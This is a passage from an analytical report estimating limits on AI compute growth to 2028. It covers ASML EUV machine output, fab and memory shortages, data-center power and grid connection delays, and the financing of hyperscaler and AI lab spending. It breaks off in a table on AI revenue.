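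| EUV machines (ASML) | About 65 a year | About 85, then 110 or more | Slow, because of specialized suppliers |

Patel says that when Google asked for more chips late in 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5% to 10% extra for 2026. TSMC is now building faster than ever. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call, says it has nearly 25 projects under way. TSMC plans 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad.

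Few of the new fabs will affect supply by 2028. TSMC is installing equipment in its second Arizona fab and has brought forward the start of volume production to the third quarter of 2027. An additional 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, should start production in the first half of 2028, too late to add much to that year's supply.

Packaging was the tightest stage of chip production a few years ago. Patel worries about it less now, because a packaging plant is much simpler than a fab. But the blogger upcurious reports in *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* that TSMC's main packaging line is sold out through 2026. TSMC counts packaging plants and fabs together in its total for Taiwan, so it is hard to tell how fast packaging capacity will grow.

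The outlook for memory is worse. Memory companies lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, and they started again only after prices had soared. Patel expects no significant new fab space until late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung are trying to produce more at their current sites.

High-bandwidth memory makes the shortage worse because it needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. Chip designers can't easily switch to ordinary DRAM, because a processor using it would spend most of its time waiting for data. Patel calculates that the high-bandwidth memory in Rubin moves about 2.5 terabytes a second along a given length of the processor's edge, while ordinary DRAM moves at most 0.13 along the same length.

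### Why the limit may move to lithography

Patel thinks the main shortage in 2026 and 2027 is factory space for new machines. TSMC and the memory companies will open their new fabs at about the same time, and will then need machines to fill them. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July earnings call, attributes 75% growth in ASML's memory business to expansion in both high-bandwidth and ordinary memory. Newer generations of memory also need more EUV layers, so each new memory fab needs more of ASML's EUV machines than older ones did.

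In July, ASML (2026) estimated that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and was studying a further 30% increase for 2028, which would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*. By October, ASML expected demand to exceed its planned supply in both years and was looking for ways to raise capacity by more than 30% in 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had asked about ordering for 2029 and 2030.

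This statement is better evidence than any outside forecast, and it suggests that lithography could start to limit chip production a little before 2028. But the seller who made it has an interest in describing strong demand, and customers who fear a shortage may ask for more machines than they will eventually buy.

Chipmakers could pay ASML far more for its machines and hardly change the cost of AI compute. Patel estimates that the machines needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips a year cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion. But ASML would still struggle to make more machines, because it depends on more than ten thousand suppliers, some of which do work that very few people can do. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at the German company Zeiss make the machines' mirrors. ASML also has to take each finished machine apart, fly it to the customer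 and rebuild it there, which takes many months.

Even so, Patel seems to have underestimated how quickly ASML could expand. In March he expected about 80 machines in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. ASML plans to reach that level in 2028 and told investors it could do so without new clean rooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). ASML also began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, as Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports, but the site will probably matter mostly after 2028.

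### From machines to gigawatts

Patel converts machines into gigawatts by counting EUV exposures. Each time a machine prints one layer on one wafer, that is one exposure.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Processors for 1 GW of Rubin chips | 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometers, 20 exposures each | 1.1M exposures |
| Memory and supporting chips for the same gigawatt | 170,000 memory wafers and 6,000 wafers at 5 nanometers | About 0.9M exposures |
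| One machine's work in a year | 75 wafers an hour, running 90% of the time | About 590,000 exposures |
| Machines needed to make 1 GW a year | 2M exposures divided by 590,000 | About 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 |

He counted 250 to 300 EUV machines already in place. ASML's plan would add about 150 by the end of 2027, bringing the total to 400 to 450. If these machines made only AI chips, they could produce 115 to 130 GW of them in 2028. But they are also needed to make processors and memory for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. If half of their time went to AI chips, they could produce about 60 GW.

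That is roughly what the forecasts require. 100 million H100e would need 62 GW by Dean's figures and about 76 GW by the corrected figures, but chips made in 2028 should need less power than the average he used. AI would therefore need about half of the world's EUV capacity in 2028. The same ratio implies that AI uses about a third in 2026, though it fits older chips less well. There are enough EUV machines for 2027, since 47 million H100e would need at most 36 GW, which would take about 125 of the more than 300 machines.

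Fab capacity could still keep production below this ceiling. Making 60 GW of Rubin chips would take about 275,000 3-nanometer wafers and about 850,000 memory wafers a month. Patel's interviewer guessed offhand that the world's 3-nanometer capacity was around 150,000 wafers a month. So even if ASML delivers every machine on time, a six-month delay at the new fabs could reduce 2028 chip production more than a shortage of machines would.

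The calculation also leaves out improvements to the machines, as Patel acknowledges. ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers. If upgrades raised output by 20% across the 400 to 450 machines, that would be equivalent to adding 80 to 90 machines, about as many as ASML plans to build in 2027. The growing number of EUV layers in each memory wafer would cancel some of that gain.

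### The Europe 2031 forecast

Europe 2031 extends the same reasoning to the end of the decade, which is the main reason it forecasts that growth will slow to 1.25x a year by 2031. It assumes about 700 EUV machines by then, which could make a total of 780 to 870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onward. Half of that would be 390 to 430 GW, slightly more than the roughly 370 GW it projects.

Europe 2031 bases its machine estimate on Patel's, so the two estimates are not independent. It also dates from June 2026, a month before ASML announced its expansion. If ASML reached 110 machines a year in 2028 and stayed at that rate, 840 to 890 machines would be in place by the end of 2031.

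A limit of 700 machines would explain only part of the slowdown at the end of the forecast. Growing 1.25x to 370 GW means adding about 75 GW in the final year, but 700 machines spending half their time on AI chips could make enough for 100 GW. The rest of the slowdown would need another cause, such as weaker demand or the memory and packaging bottlenecks that Europe 2031 names.

### Ways around the limit

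AI companies could take a larger share of existing production. Patel thinks they have nearly reached the limit, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. Judging by his own figures, though, they could still take more, at least of memory. Consumer devices still use more than half of all memory, and he expects high memory prices to cut smartphone sales from about 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027. Apple is also moving its phone processors to TSMC's newer 2-nanometer process, which frees 3-nanometer wafers for AI.

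Raising AI's share of EUV time from half to three quarters would lift the 2028 ceiling from about 60 GW to 90 GW, but the industry could not repeat that gain many times. TSMC might not fully cooperate with such a shift. Patel says TSMC prefers to give wafers to makers of ordinary server processors because it considers their business steadier, and that it favors Amazon's server processors over Amazon's AI chips for the same reason.

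Better chip designs get more compute from each wafer, even without a better manufacturing process. Nvidia made its Hopper and Blackwell chips with the same generation of process, yet Patel says Blackwell can be about 20 times as fast at running certain large models. That figure is for serving users at one particular speed and may not carry over to training. Much of the gain comes from faster connections between chips. Counting compute in H100e misses most of this gain, because each Blackwell chip counts as only 2.5 H100s. Patel uses the example to argue against going back to older 7-nanometer fabs, which need no EUV machines but couldn't make chips with all of Blackwell's improvements.

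Companies are working on 3D DRAM, which would store far more bits per EUV exposure, but Patel expects it at the end of the decade or later.

More fabs would help as long as factory space is the limit. The most ambitious proposal is Terafab, which Elon Musk wants to produce a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. Patel thinks Musk could put up the building in a year or two but would struggle to develop a manufacturing process. TSMC could supply that expertise. 张 reports that TSMC is discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity and insists that it would have to run the plant. But Terafab would also need EUV machines from ASML, and if those are scarce by 2028, a new fab would mostly take them from other fabs.

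A war, blockade or major earthquake in Taiwan could stop most advanced chip production almost at once, while the limits above slow its growth. TSMC's expansion will not remove this risk by 2028, since about two thirds of the plants it plans are in Taiwan. Its Arizona fabs could keep some production going but could not replace the output lost in Taiwan. Data centers would keep their existing chips, but the world's stock of AI compute would grow very little until production recovered.

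## Can data centers get enough electricity in time?

Data centers can probably get enough electricity through 2027, but in 2028 a growing number of chips may have to wait for power. Although the world can generate enough electricity for the build-out, delivering a gigawatt to a particular site by a given date is much harder. Power delays are hard to measure because companies rarely disclose whether a late data center was waiting for a grid connection, a transformer or a finished building.

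### Generation, connections and equipment

"Power shortage" can mean too little generation, too few grid connections or too little equipment, and each has a different remedy.

Worldwide, generation is the least worrying of these. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, expects data centers to use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. Supply is tighter in the United States, where Dean put 50 of his 62 GW. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that American consumption will rise by close to 2% in 2026, or roughly 10 GW of continuous demand, which includes air conditioning and industry as well as data centers. Even so, generation runs short mainly in a few peak hours, on very hot afternoons or very cold mornings, and many power plants are partly idle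 for most of the year.

Grid connections are a local problem, because a region can have surplus electricity but no line or substation able to carry a gigawatt to a proposed data center site. New power plants have to wait for connections too. *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (Howland, 2026) reports that about 125 GW of generation and storage was waiting in study cycles in November in the grid region run by MISO, which covers much of the central United States. Developers usually abandon many queued projects, so the 125 GW is not a forecast of new supply.

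The equipment shortage mostly affects gas turbines, which generate power, and large transformers, which change its voltage for transmission and for use in buildings. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, causing what the IEA calls a supply crunch. A data center can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building its own gas plant, but it then has to wait for turbines.

### How a large site gets power

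A developer usually goes through the steps below. The waits are rough American figures, and they differ greatly from one utility to another.

| Step | What happens | Rough wait |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer asks the local utility for a certain amount of power at a certain site | Weeks to months |
| Study | The utility and the grid operator check whether existing lines and plants could serve the site at peak times | Six months to two years |
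| Agreement | The developer pays a deposit and accepts a share of the upgrade costs | A few months |
| Equipment | The utility or the developer orders transformers and switchgear | Two to four years for the largest transformers |
| Construction | The utility builds a substation and any new lines | One to three years for a substation, four to eight for a long transmission line |
| Switching on | The site draws more power as its buildings fill with servers | Months to years |

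The range for transmission lines comes from the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*. Some of the steps overlap, and large developers order transformers before choosing a site, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the individual waits. A site beside a strong line with spare capacity might have power in two years, while one that needs a new transmission line might not get its full supply until the 2030s.

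The fastest sites show how much location matters. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, grew from 398 megawatts of IT power in June 2025 to 910 in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 grew from 239 megawatts to 946 in about eight months, partly because xAI installed its own gas turbines. But a site still waiting in a queue for power doesn't appear on a list of the largest data centers, so the list makes getting power look easier than it usually is.

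### What the IEA expects

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) projects that data centers' electricity use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030. Its annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects use of about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That figure is from the Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force (Evans, *IEA*, 2026).

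A terawatt-hour measures energy used over a period, and a gigawatt measures power at one moment. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant 1 GW load uses 8.76 TWh a year. Dividing the IEA's annual figures by 8.76 gives average power in gigawatts.

| | Electricity used in the year | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW |
| 2030, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* | 950 TWh | 108 GW |
| 2030, *World Energy Outlook* | About 1,000 TWh | About 114 GW |

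These averages are lower than the capacity data centers need, because servers do not all run at full power at once and new buildings take time to fill. The IEA notes that developers often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first. If data centers drew 60% of their maximum on average, 950 TWh would require about 180 GW of capacity. The IEA's totals also cover all data centers, including those that store files and stream video, so they can't be compared directly with the roughly 20 GW that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 needed at full load.

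The fast scenarios would require data centers' electricity use to grow faster than the IEA expects. *AI 2027* assumes 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, which would need about 76 GW. The next 100 million, in 2028, would need about 60 GW more, bringing the total to about 136 GW, around 116 GW more than three years earlier. At 60% average use, the added chips would consume about 610 TWh a year, while the IEA expects the annual use of all the world's data centers to grow by only 465 TWh by 2030. Even at 45% average use, the added chips would roughly match that growth a year or two early.

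So compute cannot follow Dean's path through 2028 if the IEA's central projection is right. The IEA says bottlenecks "across the value chain" have made faster near-term growth less likely, despite booming investment. These bottlenecks include the memory shortage and the need to raise money from capital markets, as well as electricity.

Data centers' total electricity use grew 17% in 2025, as the IEA had projected. The IEA's projection for AI looks more cautious. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, but the IEA projects that it will triple by 2030, or grow only about 25% a year. The IEA's own satellite tracking shows much faster construction. The capacity of data centers designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, according to *Key Questions*, and grew tenfold in two years, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese account of the November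 outlook.

The November outlook expresses somewhat more concern about the grid. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA now tracks 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centers would together need more electricity than the whole area now uses at its peak. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the IEA sees AI hardware disrupting equipment supply chains and expects natural gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centers by 2030.

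However, planned capacity is a poor guide to future demand. Developers often apply to several utilities for a single data center, and the IEA says that not all planned projects will be built.

### Ways around the grid

The most popular alternative in the United States is an on-site gas plant. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. About a fifth of the American projects it tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building.

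A gas plant without a grid connection has to handle breakdowns, maintenance and sudden changes in demand on its own. The IEA calculates that developers therefore have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center needs. If its estimate of 15 to 27 GW refers to generating capacity, that capacity could reliably serve only about 9 to 21 GW of data centers. That would help a good deal but would cover less than a fifth of the 116 GW increase. The IEA also doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster at large scale, given the wait for turbines. Developers can use smaller turbines and engines, which are easier to get but usually burn more fuel for the same output.

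Batteries can smooth swings in a data center's power draw and carry it through a short peak in demand on the grid. An AI data center's draw can repeatedly swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, for example when thousands of chips pause together during training. The IEA thinks data centers could install 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. Batteries store electricity but don't generate it, so they help most where the grid is short of power for only a few hours.

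Flexible demand uses the same spare capacity. A data center lets the grid operator reduce its power supply at peak times, and in return it connects sooner. In *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* (2026), electrical engineer Shalin Savalia argues that customers willing to adjust their demand will get power faster. This is an opinion piece, but the IEA recommends much the same arrangement. It is probably the cheapest way to speed up connections. A site that shut down completely for 1% of the year would lose 88 hours of computing, far less than it would gain by starting even a month earlier. The arrangement is less attractive for a company whose customers expect answers at peak times too, unless it can send their requests to another region.

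Some developers build abroad. DayOne's site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, grew from 50 MW at the end of 2024 to 240 MW in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's data, but it was still only about a quarter the size of New Carlisle. Other countries have queues too. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

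The Gulf states have cheap energy and want AI data centers, but the war in the Middle East has made them riskier places to build. The IEA notes that data centers have become targets in conflict zones. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports that the war has also disrupted gas markets and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions. This makes gas power less attractive for countries that import their fuel.

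### What power costs

Developers accept these complications because electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost. The chips cost far more, and they lose value even when idle.

Patel of SemiAnalysis estimates that a 1 GW data center costs about $50 billion. According to the Chinese business news site Yicai, Microsoft said in October that about three quarters of its capital spending went to short-lived assets, mainly processors. If the same split applies to this data center, and if the short-lived assets last five years and the rest last twenty, it costs about $8.1 billion a year, excluding electricity.

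| For a 1 GW data center | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other short-lived equipment | $37.5B over 5 years | $7.5B a year |
| Buildings and other long-lived assets | $12.5B over 20 years | $0.6B a year |
| Electricity at full load | 8.76 million megawatt-hours at $80 each | $0.7B a year |
| Electricity's share of the total | 0.7 out of 8.8 | About 8% |

The $80 is an assumption, close to what American industrial customers pay. The calculation leaves out staff, maintenance and the cost of borrowing, so electricity's true share of the total cost is probably somewhat lower than 8%. If the price of electricity doubled, the total would rise by only about 8%.

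A finished 1 GW data center that stands idle for a month waiting for power loses almost $0.7 billion in depreciation, about as much as it would spend on electricity in a year. Its owner would therefore come out ahead by paying double for electricity for one year if that let the data center start two months earlier.

On-site gas power is expensive by the power industry's standards, but its cost is small compared with that of an AI data center. Gas plants have become much more expensive since Aschenbrenner estimated about $1 billion per gigawatt in 2024. At $2.5 billion per gigawatt, a plant with 30% to 70% extra capacity for a 1 GW site would cost $3.3 to $4.3 billion, or 7% to 9% of the cost of the data center. Epoch AI has similarly argued that power is unlikely to stop the American build-out, because AI companies can afford to pay well above normal prices for gas, solar power with batteries,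 or flexible grid connections.

The argument is convincing about price but less so about time. A company that outbids others for a turbine gets its own data center running sooner, but the number of turbines made that year stays the same. Manufacturers do expand in response to high prices, but if they decide today to build a turbine or transformer factory, it will contribute little before 2028. In the meantime, by paying more, AI companies mostly get equipment that would have gone to other buyers. They can keep doing this for some time because AI is still a fairly small customer of the power industry as a whole, though not of TSMC.

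### Bills, neighbors and regulators

Spending more is also less effective against local opposition. The IEA reports that communities are opposing data centers over electricity prices, the environment and other concerns. Generating power from gas on site can increase this opposition, because residents then live near a power plant as well as a data center. In 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, threatened to sue xAI over pollution from the gas turbines at its first Memphis site.

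Electricity bills became an issue in the November 2026 US elections, when candidates of both parties blamed data centers for rising costs. The effect of data centers on bills depends on the local electricity supply. The IEA explains that where electricity is plentiful, a large and steady new customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs of plants and lines. Where supply is tight, the utility has to build more to serve that customer, and bills may rise. Other customers may also pay for unneeded lines if a utility builds for a data center that arrives late or uses less power than it requested.

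States regulate retail electricity service, and some have set rules for large new users. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites of 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. In Ohio, the utility AEP charges new data centers for at least 85% of the power they have reserved, even if they use less. Such rules raise the cost of speculative applications, so they may shorten the queue for developers who intend to build.

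The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power and transmission between states. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional grid organizations to reform or justify their rules for connecting large users, as Industrial Info Resources' *FERC to RTOs* reports. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid organizations failed to act, according to Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*. The order gave the Trump administration less than it had wanted, as Sorg and Paullin (2026) note in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*.

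The hardest case is PJM, which runs the grid in a region stretching from New Jersey to Illinois that includes the world's largest cluster of data centers, in northern Virginia. PJM wanted to be able to cut off large users that had not brought matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of that plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large users together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own generation, and making costs clearer (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

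These reforms will probably help more later in the decade than in 2028. If FERC approved PJM's plan in early 2027 and the first review began soon afterward, developers would get their results in 2028 and would still have to wait for any new lines and transformers. For data centers due to open in 2028, decisions by individual utilities and by the county boards that issue permits matter more.

### Delay or limit?

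A constant delay in getting power would reduce the number of AI chips running but not their growth rate, whereas a limit on total power would eventually stop growth. Suppose the stock of chips doubles every year, reaching 100 million H100e at the start of 2028 and 200 million at the end, and every new chip waits six months for power. About 140 million would be running at the end of 2028, a shortfall of about 60 million, but the running stock would still double every year, six months behind schedule.

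The wait for power slows growth only while it is getting longer. If the wait rose from three months to six during 2028, the stock of running chips would grow about 1.7x instead of 2x. If it rose to nine months, growth would be about 1.4x. A limit on how many gigawatts the world can connect each year would have a more lasting effect. If the limit were 30 GW a year, only about 50 million H100e could start up in 2028, and growth would be 1.5x. With the same limit in 2029, growth would be slower still, except to the extent that new chips needed less power.

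The record so far looks more like delay. The best-documented recent case is the late capacity behind Microsoft's cut in its capex guidance. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after forecasting more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Amy Hood, Microsoft's CFO, attributed the low figure partly to those delays and said that demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). She did not say what had caused the delays, and they may have had nothing to do with electricity. The capacity seems to be arriving late rather than not at all, since Microsoft opened 24 data centers that quarter and expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next.

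The case that electricity will limit the build-out by 2028 depends more on how much more power it will need than on past delays. The chips sold in 2025 needed roughly 15 to 20 GW, and those made in 2028 would need about 60 GW. Any site that needs a new large transformer or turbine by then must have ordered it already or find someone willing to sell a place in the queue. The 93 sites that the IEA tracks total around 50 GW, but that includes capacity already running and some that won't be ready by 2028. Smaller sites will add to that, but they would have to supply more than half of the 116 GW increase.

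The slowdown that Epoch AI projects for the largest sites would come mostly in 2027. The largest site should reach about 1,530 megawatts in February 2027, at Colossus 2, and only about 1,680 in January 2028, at Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which is growth of less than 10% in eleven months. An unlisted site could beat that, but developers have been looking for places with strong existing connections for several years, and the best ones are running out.

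Chips and power could also become scarce together, in which case the power shortage would matter less. If late fabs kept chip production in 2028 to 40 GW instead of 60, demand for new power would be much easier to meet. Power will hold back compute in 2028 mainly if chipmakers deliver what Dean's numbers imply. In that case, the typical wait for power seems likely to be three to six months longer than today's, and growth in the stock of running chips would fall to between 1.4x and 1.7x for the year.

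## Who pays for the build-out, and how long can they keep paying?

Profits from advertising, software, online shopping and cloud services still pay for most of the build-out, but no longer all of it. By late 2026, the hyperscalers were spending nearly everything their businesses brought in, and some were selling bonds and new shares to pay for the rest. They can probably keep this up through 2027. Spending in 2028 depends more on OpenAI and Anthropic, which have promised their suppliers much more money than they now earn.

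### Where the money comes from

Hyperscaler profits are the largest source of money for the build-out. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had $62 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) in the year to September 2026, according to Fitzgerald, down 70% from $209 billion the year before. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The four companies spent roughly $640 billion on capex over the year, so their operations brought in about $700 billion, about nine tenths of which went to capex.

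A company can have negative free cash flow and still be very profitable. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $26.2 billion in the third quarter while its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment but recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation. Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over the years a company expects to use it, so most of the cost of servers bought in 2026 will reduce profits in later years.

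Bonds cover much of the shortfall. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the quarter, and it bought back no stock. It raised more than four times its shortfall, so it was also preparing for later quarters. Its long-term debt rose about 479% in a year, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the results. Bondholders have a claim on all of Alphabet's income, including its search advertising, so they take little risk on AI itself.

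A company can also rent a data center that someone else builds. The owner borrows against the expected rent, and the tenant pays little until it moves in. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not yet started. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, which it would have to pay if those companies didn't. Fortune (2026) put such guarantees at about $51 billion in July, so they may have nearly doubled in one quarter.

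Private credit funds finance many of these rented buildings. They lend directly to companies, using money mostly from insurers, pension funds and wealthy people. They are more willing than ordinary bond buyers to design a loan around a single project, but they charge higher interest for it.

Chip makers sometimes finance their own customers. In September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built data centers with Nvidia's chips. Amazon, which makes its own AI chips, invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. It has also offered Anthropic credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Such deals speed up the build-out while AI sells well. But if sales fell, a supplier would lose revenue and the value of its investment at the same time.

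Labs cover their losses by selling shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026 and another $26 billion from private investors, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in its own IPO in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Labs pass much of this money on to cloud companies, so the labs' shareholders are also paying for data centers.

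### Meta's Louisiana data center

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is funded by several of these sources. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate company to own the campus, and they expected development to cost about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the company and Meta owns 20%. Most of the money came from bonds, and the bond manager PIMCO was the largest buyer.

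| | What it provides | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 20% of the development cost, then rent | Use of the campus |
| Blue Owl's funds | The other 80%, mostly with borrowed money | Whatever rent is left after the bond payments |
| Bond investors | Loans that run until 2049 | Interest and repayment, out of the rent |
| Chip and server makers | Equipment | Payment directly from Meta |

The bonds last much longer than Meta's first lease, which runs for only four years, although Meta can extend it. To reassure lenders, Meta promised to pay the project company if Meta leaves within the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value. That payment is capped, so the investors would bear any loss beyond the cap.

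This arrangement keeps most of the debt off Meta's balance sheet and most of the cost out of its capex. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of the Louisiana project and a similar one in Texas at $41 billion. Outside investors' 80% share is about $33 billion, which doesn't appear in the hyperscalers' capex totals. Meta starts paying rent in 2028 in Texas and in 2029 in Louisiana, so a company that looks able to afford its data centers in 2026 may have much larger bills two or three years later.

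The project company already has its construction money, so builders will probably finish the campus even if Meta's finances get worse. But the $27 billion pays only for buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Meta buys the chips itself and can still decide how many to order each year. If money became tight, Meta could cut chip orders more easily than construction, and that would reduce compute almost at once.

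### Contracts, guarantees and plans

The largest figures in news reports mix signed contracts with guarantees and forecasts. They also overlap, so adding them up would count some spending twice. For example, Google buys chips partly because Anthropic has promised to rent them.

| | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Google's purchase commitments | $924B | Signed contracts, with payments spread over many years |
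| Google's guarantees for other companies | $98.5B | Google pays only if the other company fails to |
| Anthropic's firm commitments | About $682B | Signed contracts, with some exceptions |
| Anthropic's conditional commitments | About $214B | Someone can end the contract, or conditions still apply |
| OpenAI's compute commitments through 2030 | About $750B | Contracts, but with no public breakdown |
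| OpenAI's compute and infrastructure plan, 2026 to 2030 | $856B | A forecast that includes uncommitted spending |
| Capex of the four hyperscalers in 2027 | About $1T | An outside forecast, partly covered by contracts |

Google's $924 billion in contracts is more than four times its planned capex for 2026. The contracts cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, so not all of the money will buy compute. But Google could not quickly cut its spending to its 2024 level without breaking or renegotiating some of them.

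Anthropic has published the most detail about its commitments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives the breakdown from the company's IPO filing. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not it uses the compute, with some exceptions. On top of the $895.4 billion total, it expects to pay $150 to $175 billion under agreements without a fixed price. Some contracts are conditional and depend partly on whether suppliers can get financing, sites and permits, so Anthropic could lose planned compute because a supplier couldn't get financing, even if its own business was doing well.

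Only $69.8 billion of the $895 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic can pay that bill, since its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year and it has just raised almost $118 billion. About $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue, which grew 47% in the third quarter, would have to grow by a little more than half to match that average.

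Anthropic's net losses are a poor guide to whether it can pay, because they come mostly from accounting charges on financing agreements. These charges made up $94 billion of its $104 billion net loss over the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). In the third quarter, it had a net loss of $23.3 billion, but its operating loss, which excludes the charge, was $567 million.

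OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its commitments to cloud companies were about $665 billion at the end of 2025 (龙, 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*) and have since risen to about $750 billion. If OpenAI has to pay all of that between late 2026 and the end of 2030, its payments will average about $175 billion a year, or 3.5 times its annualized revenue of about $50 billion.

OpenAI's plans have also changed quickly. In February it told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, and in July it gave a figure of $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July figure also covers infrastructure, so some of the increase may reflect only the broader definition. OpenAI's own projected cash burn could fall while the total rose because it expected partners to finance much of the construction.

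### The revenue that $1 trillion of spending needs

Suppose the four hyperscalers spend $1 trillion in 2027 and split it as Google split its infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026, with 65% for servers and networking and 35% for data centers. Google expects the servers to last six years, and 20 years is a reasonable assumption for the data centers. Depreciation on that spending would then be about $126 billion a year ($650 billion divided by six, plus $350 billion divided by 20).

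| Assumptions for $1 trillion of spending | Depreciation per year |
|---|---|
| 65% on servers lasting six years, 35% on buildings lasting 20 | $126B |
| The same, but buildings last 40 years | $117B |
| The same, but servers last four years | $180B |
| 75% on equipment lasting five years, 25% on buildings lasting 20 | $163B |

How long the servers last matters far more than how long the buildings do. Companies don't yet know how long AI chips will stay profitable to run. Owners who are short of power may replace old chips early with more efficient ones. But when chips are scarce, customers will keep renting old ones as long as they work.

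Depreciation is about half of the annual cost. At Patel's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion would pay for about 20 GW, and the electricity would cost about $14 billion a year at $80 per megawatt-hour. Staff and maintenance might cost another $10 billion. Investors also expect a return, which at 10% would be $100 billion in the first year and less as the equipment loses value. Including depreciation, the first-year total is about $250 billion.

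Revenue also has to cover spending from earlier years. The four hyperscalers will have spent about $2.2 trillion from 2025 through 2027, and on the same assumptions that spending would cost them about $500 billion in 2028. Some of it is for warehouses, advertising systems and ordinary cloud computing. If those account for a quarter, AI would need to earn about $380 billion in 2028 to cover the rest of that year's cost.

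### What AI earns now

Money often passes from a lab's customers to the lab and then to a cloud company. If the lab and the cloud company both record it as AI revenue, adding their figures counts it twice.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Counts toward AI revenue? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay Anthropic | $17B | Yes |
| Customers pay OpenAI | $10B | Yes |
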